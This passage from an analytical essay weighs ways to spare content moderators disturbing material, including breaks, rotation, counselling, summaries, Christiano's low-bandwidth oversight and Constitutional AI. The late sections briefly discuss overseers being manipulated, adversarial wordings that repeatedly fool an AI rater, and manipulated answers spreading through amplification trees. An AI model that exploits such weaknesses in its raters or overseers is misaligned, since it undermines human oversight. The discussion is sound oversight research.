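Changing or removing part of a post can also remove evidence a moderator needs to judge it. Muting a video may spare her the screams, but she could miss a spoken threat or a narrator explaining that the scene is a training exercise. Shrinking an image to a thumbnail makes captions and faces harder to see as well as wounds. These changes could plausibly affect decisions, but experiments on still images can't show by how much.

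Das and colleagues cite press reports that Facebook's moderators could decide some cases from the words in a post without looking at the picture. If the caption itself breaks a rule, the moderator can remove the post without seeing the image. She still has to look when the caption is harmless, because a cheerful sentence can accompany a picture of abuse. Reading the text first would therefore spare her some images without the loss of accuracy that comes from relying on text alone.

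When the words themselves are disturbing, the reviewer can't avoid them in this way. Softening them may not help either, since it did not reduce fatigue in the *HateBuffer* experiment. A colleague or an AI system could write a summary to replace the post, but the reviewer would then depend on the summary for any detail that could change her answer. If a summary of the street fight left out a news caption, for example, a careful moderator might remove a post that the rules allow. To test summaries fairly, researchers would have to compare reviewers' answers with the correct answers for the original posts, and record how often reviewers asked to see the originals.

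## Exposure limits, breaks, training and care after exposure

Employers can also leave the content unaltered and instead limit how long a reviewer spends on violent material, let her skip an item, or pay for a counsellor. These measures avoid the main drawback of blurring because they hide nothing from her. But they affect who reviews which items, how quickly, and with how much experience, each of which can change the accuracy of the answers.

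OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), recommends most of these measures in its article on people who review online content. However, McDonough and colleagues note that researchers have tested few interventions for moderators, and that those tested have had limited success.

### Daily limits and rotation

OSHwiki advises employers to cap the hours spent on the most burdensome content and to alternate it with neutral tasks, but it does not specify a number of hours. A cap is meant to reduce each person's exposure and give them more time to recover.

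If daily hours are capped, though, other people have to review the remaining content unless software removes some of it. Suppose a platform has 60 hours of violent video to review every day. Ten people could each do six hours, or 30 people could each do two. Whether the cap reduces the number of people with lasting symptoms depends on how the risk grows with daily hours. The risks below are invented.

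| How risk grows | 10 people, 6 hours each | 30 people, 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to hours | 30% risk, 3 people harmed | 10% risk, 3 people harmed |
| Slowly at first, then faster | 30% risk, 3 people harmed | 4% risk, about 1 person harmed |
| Quickly at first, then levels off | 30% risk, 3 people harmed | 20% risk, 6 people harmed |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Gauthier and colleagues found no link between hours and symptoms in their survey, which would fit the last row, but most of the moderators surveyed worked within a narrow range of hours. Even if the last row is right, a cap lowers the risk for each person who does the work, and an employer might reasonably think that fairer.

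Rotation can reduce expertise. A moderator who reviews extremist videos every day learns which songs and symbols matter, and she may miss some of them if she does this work only one week in four. The studies of moderators described so far do not measure this loss. She may also be stricter on her first day back after a week of reviewing insults, because the videos seem worse by contrast. Employers could start each rotation with a short set of items with known answers, which would reveal both problems and remind her what standard to apply.

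### What to do in a break

In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) tested whether pleasant pictures make breaks more restful. They recruited 387 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nearly all had moderated before, most for less than 15 hours a week. Participants decided which of several hundred short posts, many of them racist or threatening, should be removed. After every 20 posts they could take a 30-second break. One group saw only the words "Take a break!", while the others also saw a picture of a baby animal or a beautiful landscape.

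Moderators with more than two years' experience ended the task more tired and more distressed if they had seen the pictures than if they had seen only the words. The difference in tiredness was nearly half a standard deviation. The difference in distress was 0.64 standard deviations for pictures of animals and 0.77 for landscapes. Less experienced moderators showed no clear difference. Cook and colleagues write that the pictures also increased stress, but the difference in stress between types of break fell just short of significance (p = 0.05).

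The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from those numbers. Because of a survey setup error, participants chose one of three links with nearly identical names instead of being randomly assigned. Their choices were probably close to random, but Cook and colleagues measured stress, fatigue and distress only after the task, so they couldn't check whether the groups had felt the same beforehand.

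The researchers suggest several explanations. Pictures of kittens might remind experienced moderators of the innocent people they are trying to protect, which would add to their exhaustion. Any picture might interrupt a rest. Or a racist post might feel worse in contrast to a picture of a waterfall. If contrast is responsible, the pictures could also make moderators stricter with borderline posts. The researchers do not compare accuracy in their results, although they had agreed in advance which posts should be removed.

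In contrast, *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* found in experiments that people who moderated videos felt less negative when positive videos appeared between the disturbing ones. The difference could come from the use of video instead of text or from the participants' experience. Testing both kinds of break with the same moderators would help explain it.

Neither result shows whether breaks themselves help, since everyone in Cook and colleagues' experiment had them. Breaks also leave less time for each item if the quota stays the same. If a moderator with 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift took 30 seconds off after every 20, she would lose 37.5 minutes and have just under 18 seconds per item instead of 19. An employer who adds breaks without lowering the quota may therefore make moderators rush, even if the breaks reduce their fatigue.

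Moderators may care more about controlling their breaks than about what is on the screen. One former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues he would have liked to watch football highlights or music after seeing bad content, but his employer blocked YouTube. Another said the platform's training emphasised wellness, but on the job it was "just working, working, working".

### The right to skip

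OSHwiki recommends letting reviewers skip or reassign particularly disturbing items without penalty. This could improve accuracy as well as wellbeing. A moderator who can't bear to watch a video but has to make a decision may guess after two seconds, and her employer can't tell that guess from any other decision. If she can pass the video on, her employer knows it still needs a proper review.

The items a moderator skips go to her colleagues. Suppose ten moderators share 100 severe videos a day. If seven of them skip every one, the other three will each review about 33 instead of 10. Those three may be the people who cope best or the ones who most fear losing their jobs.

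Skipping could also change how much harmful content gets flagged. If the moderators who find violence least upsetting also rate it as less severe, the worst videos will end up with the most lenient judges because others will skip them. Nobody appears to have tested this. A company could check by occasionally giving several people skipped items whose correct ratings are already known. It could also limit how many skipped items any one person receives.

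A former TikTok moderator interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues proposed making this specialisation official by having a few people review the most dangerous queue, with longer breaks and special treatment. This would preserve expertise and let the employer focus its support on the people who need it most. It would also concentrate the exposure, so the plan is reasonable only if those people volunteer and can leave the queue without losing pay.

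### Choosing who does the work

Some employers screen applicants for traits that are supposed to help them cope. Even a fairly good test would make many mistakes. Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants would become seriously distressed by the job, and a test correctly classifies 70% of them and 70% of the others. The employer would reject 175 people who would have become distressed and 225 who would not. Of the 600 people left, 75 (12.5%) would still become distressed, half the 25% rate without screening.

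Applicants who need the job also have a reason to give the answers they think the employer wants. Screening for calm people could affect decisions too, because a team whose members all react mildly to violence may agree about a video that most users would find intolerable.

Honest job advertisements help applicants decide whether the work suits them. Several of the African moderators said advertisements had used terms such as "customer service" or "translation", and one learned what the job was on the first day of training. Another said the training videos were not violent. By the time they found out what the job involved, many had moved to another country and could not afford to leave. Their employers had not assessed their mental health before hiring them.

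### Resilience training

Resilience programmes aim to teach moderators to recognise and manage their reactions before they become lasting symptoms. In a dissertation on one company's programme, Steiger (2020) found little peer-reviewed guidance on designing or evaluating such programmes.

In 2022 Steiger and colleagues published results from a three-month programme for moderators. McDonough and colleagues, summarising the study, report that burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed stable, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly but remained in the standard range. They describe a comparison of scores before and after the programme and do not mention a control group.

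Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether the programme kept moderators' scores from getting worse or had no effect on those measures. The slight fall in resilience is equally ambiguous, because it might have been larger without the training.

A longer study has a similar problem. In *Longitudinal Comparison of Psychological Outcomes of Professional Content Moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues followed 311 moderators in TaskUs' resilience programme and measured their stress, burnout and resilience three times over 18 months. TaskUs, which employs all the researchers, presents the participants' scores as stable. Stable scores would be encouraging if similar moderators without the programme had got worse, but less so if the most distressed participants had left before the last measurement.

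Companies could run a fairer test without denying anyone the training. They rarely need to train everyone in the same month, so they could randomly choose who goes first and compare the two groups before the second group starts. With 311 participants, this comparison would reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Adding posts with known answers to both groups' queues would also show whether the training changed their decisions.

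Veeva's *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Workshop for Content Moderators* describes a pilot of a four-session workshop. The pilot assesses whether the workshop is practical and acceptable to moderators, which researchers need to know before a larger trial. It can't establish that the workshop is effective.

### Why moderators distrusted company counselling

All 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful. Their main complaint was that what they told counsellors reached managers and colleagues, and some said they had stopped talking about anything sensitive. Confidentiality also matters for accuracy, because a moderator who has started to skim violent videos is unlikely to admit it to a counsellor who may tell her manager.

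Some counsellors seemed unprepared for the work. One moderator said his counsellor told him only that everything would be okay. Another said a therapist asked her what the worst part of an image had been, which made her imagine it again.

There were also too few therapists. One moderator calculated that two therapists could each see at most 21 people a day, assuming 20-minute sessions, while more than 200 moderators worked on the same shift. With 30-minute sessions, the two could see 28 people between them, or about 14% of the shift.

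Some group activities took place at weekends, when moderators wanted to rest, and one moderator said that managers threatened to deduct the cost from the pay of anyone who did not attend. Counsellors sometimes passed complaints about working conditions to senior managers, who did not act on them.

These interviews show how counselling can fail, but not how often it does. The researchers chose interviewees partly for the detail of their survey answers, which may have favoured people with more to complain about. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 60.6% of moderators said the wellness service made them feel valued or heard. This suggests that some services are much better than those described in the interviews, although moderators can feel heard without being less distressed.

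The moderators wanted therapists from outside the company who had experience with trauma, and regular appointments so that nobody would have to ask for help. OSHwiki recommends keeping counselling separate from performance reviews and continuing it after a contract ends. One former Meta moderator who had returned to South Africa said she had been given only a Kenyan telephone number, which she could not afford to call.

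### Playing Tetris after a distressing film

Some psychologists have tried to prevent intrusions by giving people a visual task, such as playing Tetris, soon after they see something distressing. The brain takes up to about six hours to stabilise a new memory. In theory, this uses some of the same limited capacity for handling images as the game does, so if people play during that time, the images should be stored less strongly and return less often.

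Studies have found that people who play Tetris after watching a distressing film have fewer intrusive memories of it. Badawi, Steel and Berle (2022), in *Visuospatial Working Memory Tasks May Not Reduce the Intensity or Distress*, cite effects of 0.62 and 0.70 standard deviations from a study by Holmes and colleagues, and 0.91 from another study. They then asked whether the remaining intrusive memories were less upsetting.

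Participants watched ten and a half minutes of clips about death and injury, then went about their day for four hours. When they returned, they saw a still from each clip for three seconds. They were then randomly assigned to spend 12 minutes playing Tetris, repeating sequences of flashing squares, or sitting in silence. For the next week, they recorded intrusive memories of the clips on their phones up to three times a day.

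An earlier paper on the same experiment had reported fewer intrusions, but among the 107 people analysed, the tasks made no significant difference to how intense or distressing the intrusions were. Average distress was 2.3 out of 10 after Tetris and 2.4 after silence. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since the margin of error allows for a true reduction of about 0.8 points. Having fewer intrusions may also help, even if each one is just as distressing.

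Badawi and colleagues did not measure work performance, so their results can't show whether fewer intrusions lead to better decisions. Intrusions probably affect only a tiny share of a moderator's decisions, so halving the number of intrusions would barely change her overall accuracy, though it might improve her accuracy more on violent posts.

The procedure would also be awkward to use at work. A moderator who saw a killing at 9 a.m. would need to play the game by 3 p.m., then return to a queue that might contain another killing. If she had reviewed 40 violent videos, somebody would have to decide which to show her again as reminders. An employer would also want to know whether the game weakens memories she needs, such as a face that would help her recognise the same victim in a later video.

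### Legal duties and settlements

EU law gives employers a general duty to protect workers' health, including mental health, in every aspect of their work. The duty covers employees but generally not the self-employed, and many content reviewers are freelancers or find their work through online platforms. According to OSHwiki, it is reasonable to assume that a separate directive requires large companies to look for serious harm among their contractors. OSHwiki does not mention a legal maximum for hours of exposure.

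A 2024 directive requires digital labour platforms to assess the psychosocial risks of the automated systems they use to monitor workers and make decisions about them. Its preamble says that platforms should not use automated monitoring to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching for slower reactions as a sign that a moderator needs a break. The preamble could complicate this if the inference were automated.

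Some moderators have won compensation through lawsuits. McDonough and colleagues cite the $52 million Meta paid to settle with moderators who had developed PTSD on the job. Such payments give companies a financial reason to prevent harm, but by themselves they do not limit what moderators have to watch.

A legal cap on hours would also have to account for how reviewers are paid. OSHwiki warns that workers may bypass safeguards to earn more or finish faster. A reviewer paid per item could reach her limit on one platform and continue on another, where nobody would know how much she had already seen.

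## Narrow channels and AI reviewers as substitutes for human exposure

Reviewers who get breaks and counselling still have to look at disturbing posts. AI researchers have proposed keeping most of this material away from people, either by showing each person only a tiny fragment or by having software do the reviewing. Both methods can introduce new errors, because a person who sees only a fragment has less information, and software review takes the decision away from people.

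### How a narrow channel works

In low-bandwidth oversight, a form of amplification, each overseer sees only a very small piece of information. Christiano proposed it in *Universality and security amplification* to protect overseers from manipulative messages, but it would also limit their exposure to gore.

The torture scene on page 40 may be fiction or a plan. The first overseer receives the question "Is [text] fiction or a plan?", where "[text]" stands for a page she can't open. She passes the page on with simpler questions, such as "Does [text] name a person?" and "Does [text] give a date?" Other overseers divide the page into lines and the lines into phrases, until someone sees only "on Friday" and answers that this is a day. The answers go back up the tree. The first overseer learns that the page names a person, a day and a street, and decides from that list.

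The pieces would have to be very small. Christiano felt fairly safe with 100 million possible inputs, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 100 million two-word phrases. Seven-word phrases give 10²⁸ possibilities, close to the 10³⁰ he considered unsafe.

Christiano also suggests a way to measure whether a piece is simpler than the question it came from:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability that he would produce the question Q if asked for a random question, so an unusual, elaborate question has a high complexity, k. A piece is simpler if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If overseers split each question into 16 parts, no single original question should account for more than 1/32 of the total probability of the questions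 that could have produced a given piece. Christiano expects a better definition to replace this one.

A similar test might help predict distress. "On Friday" could come from almost any page, but "severed hand" could come from only a few, and an overseer who reads it may imagine the rest, as viewers of blurred pictures might. Splitting also spreads the exposure, since a 400-word page makes 200 two-word pieces that could go to 200 people instead of one. Most of them would probably see nothing upsetting, but the experiments on blurred images are a reason to test this before relying on it.

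Christiano has tried a version for pictures, in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about where two lines meet. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. A single pixel of a photograph of a corpse wouldn't upset the judge, but the debaters have to know what the whole picture shows, so the method protects people only if the debaters are machines.

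Because the number of possible inputs is limited, developers could also record a person's answers in advance and use the resulting table in her place. She could write the answers when she was calm, and colleagues could check them. But at 30 seconds each, 100 million answers would take more than 400 years of full-time work. Any mistake left in the table would recur whenever that input came up.

### What a fragment leaves out

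Christiano credits Wei Dai with an example that shows the main drawback of narrow channels. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. She can't turn it into rules for people who each see only two words.

The French sentence "Il est mort de rire", for instance, means that a man is laughing very hard. An overseer who saw only "il est mort" would report that he was dead. Another who saw only "de rire" would report something about laughter, and neither would know that the sentence was harmless.

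Christiano writes that after enough splitting, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He hopes it could learn to use outside help safely, including human experts. But an expert who translates a whole threat has to read it, so a human is again exposed to it.

Dai expects a similar loss in understanding what people mean. An overseer who works from small pieces would take language too literally and often miss ambiguity. This would be a serious problem for the torture scene, since novels also mention names, days and streets. A reader might recognise fiction from the tone of the page, but that tone isn't visible in any two-word piece.

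Small errors also add up, as in the four-question tree earlier. If a decision needs 20 correct answers and overseers get each one right 99% of the time, independently, the decision will be right only about 82% of the time. An upset reviewer who read the whole page and was right 92% of the time would do better. To match her, the overseers would need to get each answer right about 99.6% of the time, unless they had a good way of catching mistakes.

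### Software that takes the easy cases

Companies already reduce exposure in a simpler way, by letting software decide some cases without a person. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes how language models handle easy cases quickly, while hard cases, such as those with unclear intent, go to a human reviewer along with the model's reasons. A model can also point the reviewer to the rule that seems to apply.

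Chatbot companies depend on software even more. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that they rely heavily on automated moderation because chatbots reply immediately, with no human moderator involved as the reply is generated. Social platforms still use human moderators, and *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) describes them as indispensable because many decisions are subtle, mistakes can have serious consequences, and both the content and the rules keep changing.

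Moderators may therefore review fewer posts, with a larger share of hard ones. The effect on each moderator depends on staffing. In this invented example, a moderator starts with 1,000 posts a day, of which 940 are clear (30 of them graphic) and 60 are ambiguous (20 of them graphic). She misjudges 2% of the clear posts and 20% of the ambiguous ones. A filter then removes 90% of the clear posts from her queue.

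| Per moderator, per day | Before the filter | After, same staff | After, staff cut to keep 1,000 posts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 154 | 1,000 |
| Graphic posts | 50 | 23 | 149 |
| Ambiguous posts | 60 | 60 | 390 |
| Error rate | 3% | 9% | 9% |

The same filter could halve a moderator's exposure to graphic posts or triple it. She probably couldn't review 1,000 posts a day, because ambiguous posts take longer, but the share of graphic posts would still rise from 5% to 15%. Her error rate would also triple, even though her judgment hadn't changed. A manager who didn't know the mix had changed might blame distress or carelessness.

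The remaining posts could also be less gruesome. Graphic posts may be easy for software to classify, as they are for some moderators. The filter would then catch most of the beheadings and leave arguments, insults and jokes. This would spare moderators some horror but also remove the posts that some of them find easiest to classify.

*The Gray Area* (2026) examines difficult cases on Reddit, where moderators disputed roughly one decision in seven. Many disputes concerned trolling, hate or harassment. Moderators often reversed automated removals, and did so more as they gained experience. Language models did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones.

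These results support sending ambiguous cases to people, but they don't show that the remaining work is more distressing, because ambiguous posts aren't necessarily distressing. Platforms could find out by counting how many graphic posts each moderator sees per day before and after they introduce a filter.

A model's explanations can help moderators with hard cases. *HateBuffer* cites research in which explanations of why content broke a community's rules reduced the time moderators needed. But a tired moderator might accept a wrong explanation because it sounds sensible. An employer could check for this by attaching wrong explanations to a few posts for which the correct decision is already known.

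### Models that rate other models

AI developers can also replace human raters with a model and a list of written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes the older method, in which contractors chose the better of two responses from a model. One drawback of that method was that contractors might have to read disturbing responses.

Anthropic's alternative has two stages. In the first, a model writes a response, criticises it according to a principle from the list, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on this process. In the second, a model compares two responses and chooses the less harmful one, again according to a principle, and these choices replace human ratings in training. Anthropic says this removes harmful behaviour "without needing lots of humans to view large amounts of disturbing, traumatic content".

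The method reduces exposure but does not end it. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, used no human ratings of harmlessness but still used human ratings of helpfulness, and its stated goal was not to remove human supervision entirely. Much of its red-teaming data came from an earlier Anthropic project, in which people had attacked models by hand and seen the disturbing replies.

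Anthropic still uses written principles to train its models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, a new version of these principles, that the document plays a crucial role in training. This does not show how much disturbing material the company's staff and contractors still read.

A written principle is easier to change than a person's habits. For example, when some models trained this way became judgmental, Anthropic added principles that asked for a proportionate response. But Anthropic also found that long, specific principles tended to work less well than broad ones. That could be a problem for platforms, whose rules have many exceptions, although newer models may handle detailed rules better.

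### Learning from distressed reviewers

Other filters learn from moderators' past decisions, so they may also learn the moderators' mistakes. Suppose a team's hit rate falls from 84% to 69% after a year of violent videos, and its false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 7%. The team has shifted towards "harmless", as described at the start, with no loss of sensitivity.

A filter that imitated the team perfectly would miss 31% of harmful posts, nearly twice as many as the team missed before. If developers tested it against more of the team's decisions, it would still appear 100% accurate.

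Random mistakes are less of a problem than shared ones. If moderators wrongly approve one in ten videos of beatings for no consistent reason, a model can still learn that such videos usually break the rules. It could even be more consistent than the people it learned from. But the model can't correct a mistake this way if most of the team makes it.

Reviewers avoiding distressing content could do the most damage. If a reviewer skips the most gruesome videos and the software labels them "harmless", a model trained on those labels could learn to approve the worst material on the platform. Developers can prevent this by recording skipped items as unanswered.

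A shifted threshold is fairly easy to correct once someone has noticed it. Many filters score each post, and developers can change the score at which the filter removes it. To choose the new score, they need correct answers from people whose standards haven't shifted in the same way. They could also train one filter on decisions from moderators' first weeks and another on those from a year later, then compare the two on the same posts.

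### Whether emotional text affects a model

A model that rates violent text might also be affected by it. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) describes an early test in which models wrote about 100 words on something that made them anxious, or on a fact they knew. Researchers then put that text before the items of an anxiety questionnaire, and the anxious text raised the models' scores.

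Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, tested how first-person accounts of trauma affect GPT-4's answers to an anxiety questionnaire. They placed a roughly 300-word account of an event such as a car accident or an ambush before each of 20 statements, such as "I am tense". GPT-4 rated how well each statement applied to its current state. Its total score, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from about 31 without an account to 68 with one. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the score was about 45.

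These scores are not evidence that GPT-4 felt anxious. Language models produce text that fits what came before, and "very much so" is a natural reply to "I am tense" after a first-person account of an ambush. The model may have produced the answers the narrator would give. Ben-Zion and colleagues call the model's "anxiety" a metaphor.

The scores also can't show whether the accounts made GPT-4's decisions worse, because the questionnaire has no correct answers. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that relaxation text could reduce bias, but they did not measure bias or accuracy. Surveys of moderators' symptoms likewise can't show whether the moderators' decisions got worse.

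Tests with correct answers have found much smaller effects. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short emotional sentences (such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!") before questions on mathematics, medicine, reading, general reasoning, common sense and social situations. Accuracy usually changed very little. It varied most on the social questions, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

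*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) reports similar results for factual questions. Emotional additions changed accuracy by about 2% at most, and only one of the four emotions, anger, lowered it.

Emotion can still change how a model presents its advice. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared patients who feared that a bulge in a brain artery would burst with patients who feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with its recommendation in 4.5% of replies to the first group and 30% of replies to the second. If a model's explanations for moderators varied in the same way, a moderator in a hurry might miss the main point more often on emotional posts.

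None of these experiments tested a model that had to judge a long, disturbing text. Zhao and colleagues' main experiment added only one short sentence expressing the user's feelings about an ordinary question. A better test would give models the graphic and plain versions of conversations proposed earlier for human overseers. This would cost less than testing people, and researchers could run it thousands of times without upsetting anyone.

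Developers can also have the model rate each post in a separate session, so that one post doesn't influence the rating of the next. If they put 50 posts into one session to save money, the earlier posts might change the later ratings, much as they can with a human reviewer.

### Comparing the new errors with the old ones

Replacing a disturbing post with a summary improves accuracy only if the summary causes fewer errors than it prevents. Suppose again that a reviewer is wrong about 5% of ordinary posts and 8% of disturbing ones. A summary that removes all the distress would at best lower her error rate on disturbing posts to 5%.

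But the summary may leave out the detail that decides the case. If the reviewer is always wrong when this happens, the benefit disappears once summaries omit that detail in about 3.2% of posts. If she still guesses correctly half the time, it disappears at about 6.7%. An employer might reasonably accept a few more errors to protect its staff, but it should know how many.

Rewording can also cause errors in models. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics test, adding an emotional sentence before the question lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, while rewriting the question in an emotional style lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The experiment did not include neutral rewrites, so some of the harm may have come from the emotional style. Even so, rewriting a post to make it less upsetting could lower a model's accuracy more than the upsetting words would.

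Summaries might fail most often on the worst material. A model trained to avoid describing violence could reduce a detailed account of torture to "a violent scene" and leave out the address that makes it a plan. The reviewer would miss the same detail as someone who had skimmed the page. She could ask for the original, but only if something in the summary made her suspicious.

An AI rater should also be at least as accurate as the people it replaces on the same disturbing posts. Even if it makes fewer mistakes, they may be more predictable, because one model rates everything. Someone who finds a wording that fools it can use that wording repeatedly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises a related concern about amplification, in which one manipulated answer could spread through the rest of a question tree.

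Some people still have to look at disturbing posts to measure an AI rater's mistakes. If the rater's true error rate is 6%, checking about 960 randomly chosen posts would usually estimate that rate to within 1.5 percentage points. Twenty people could check 48 posts each, with as much time as they needed. If the rater handled 100,000 disturbing posts in a month, the reviewers would see fewer than 1% of them.
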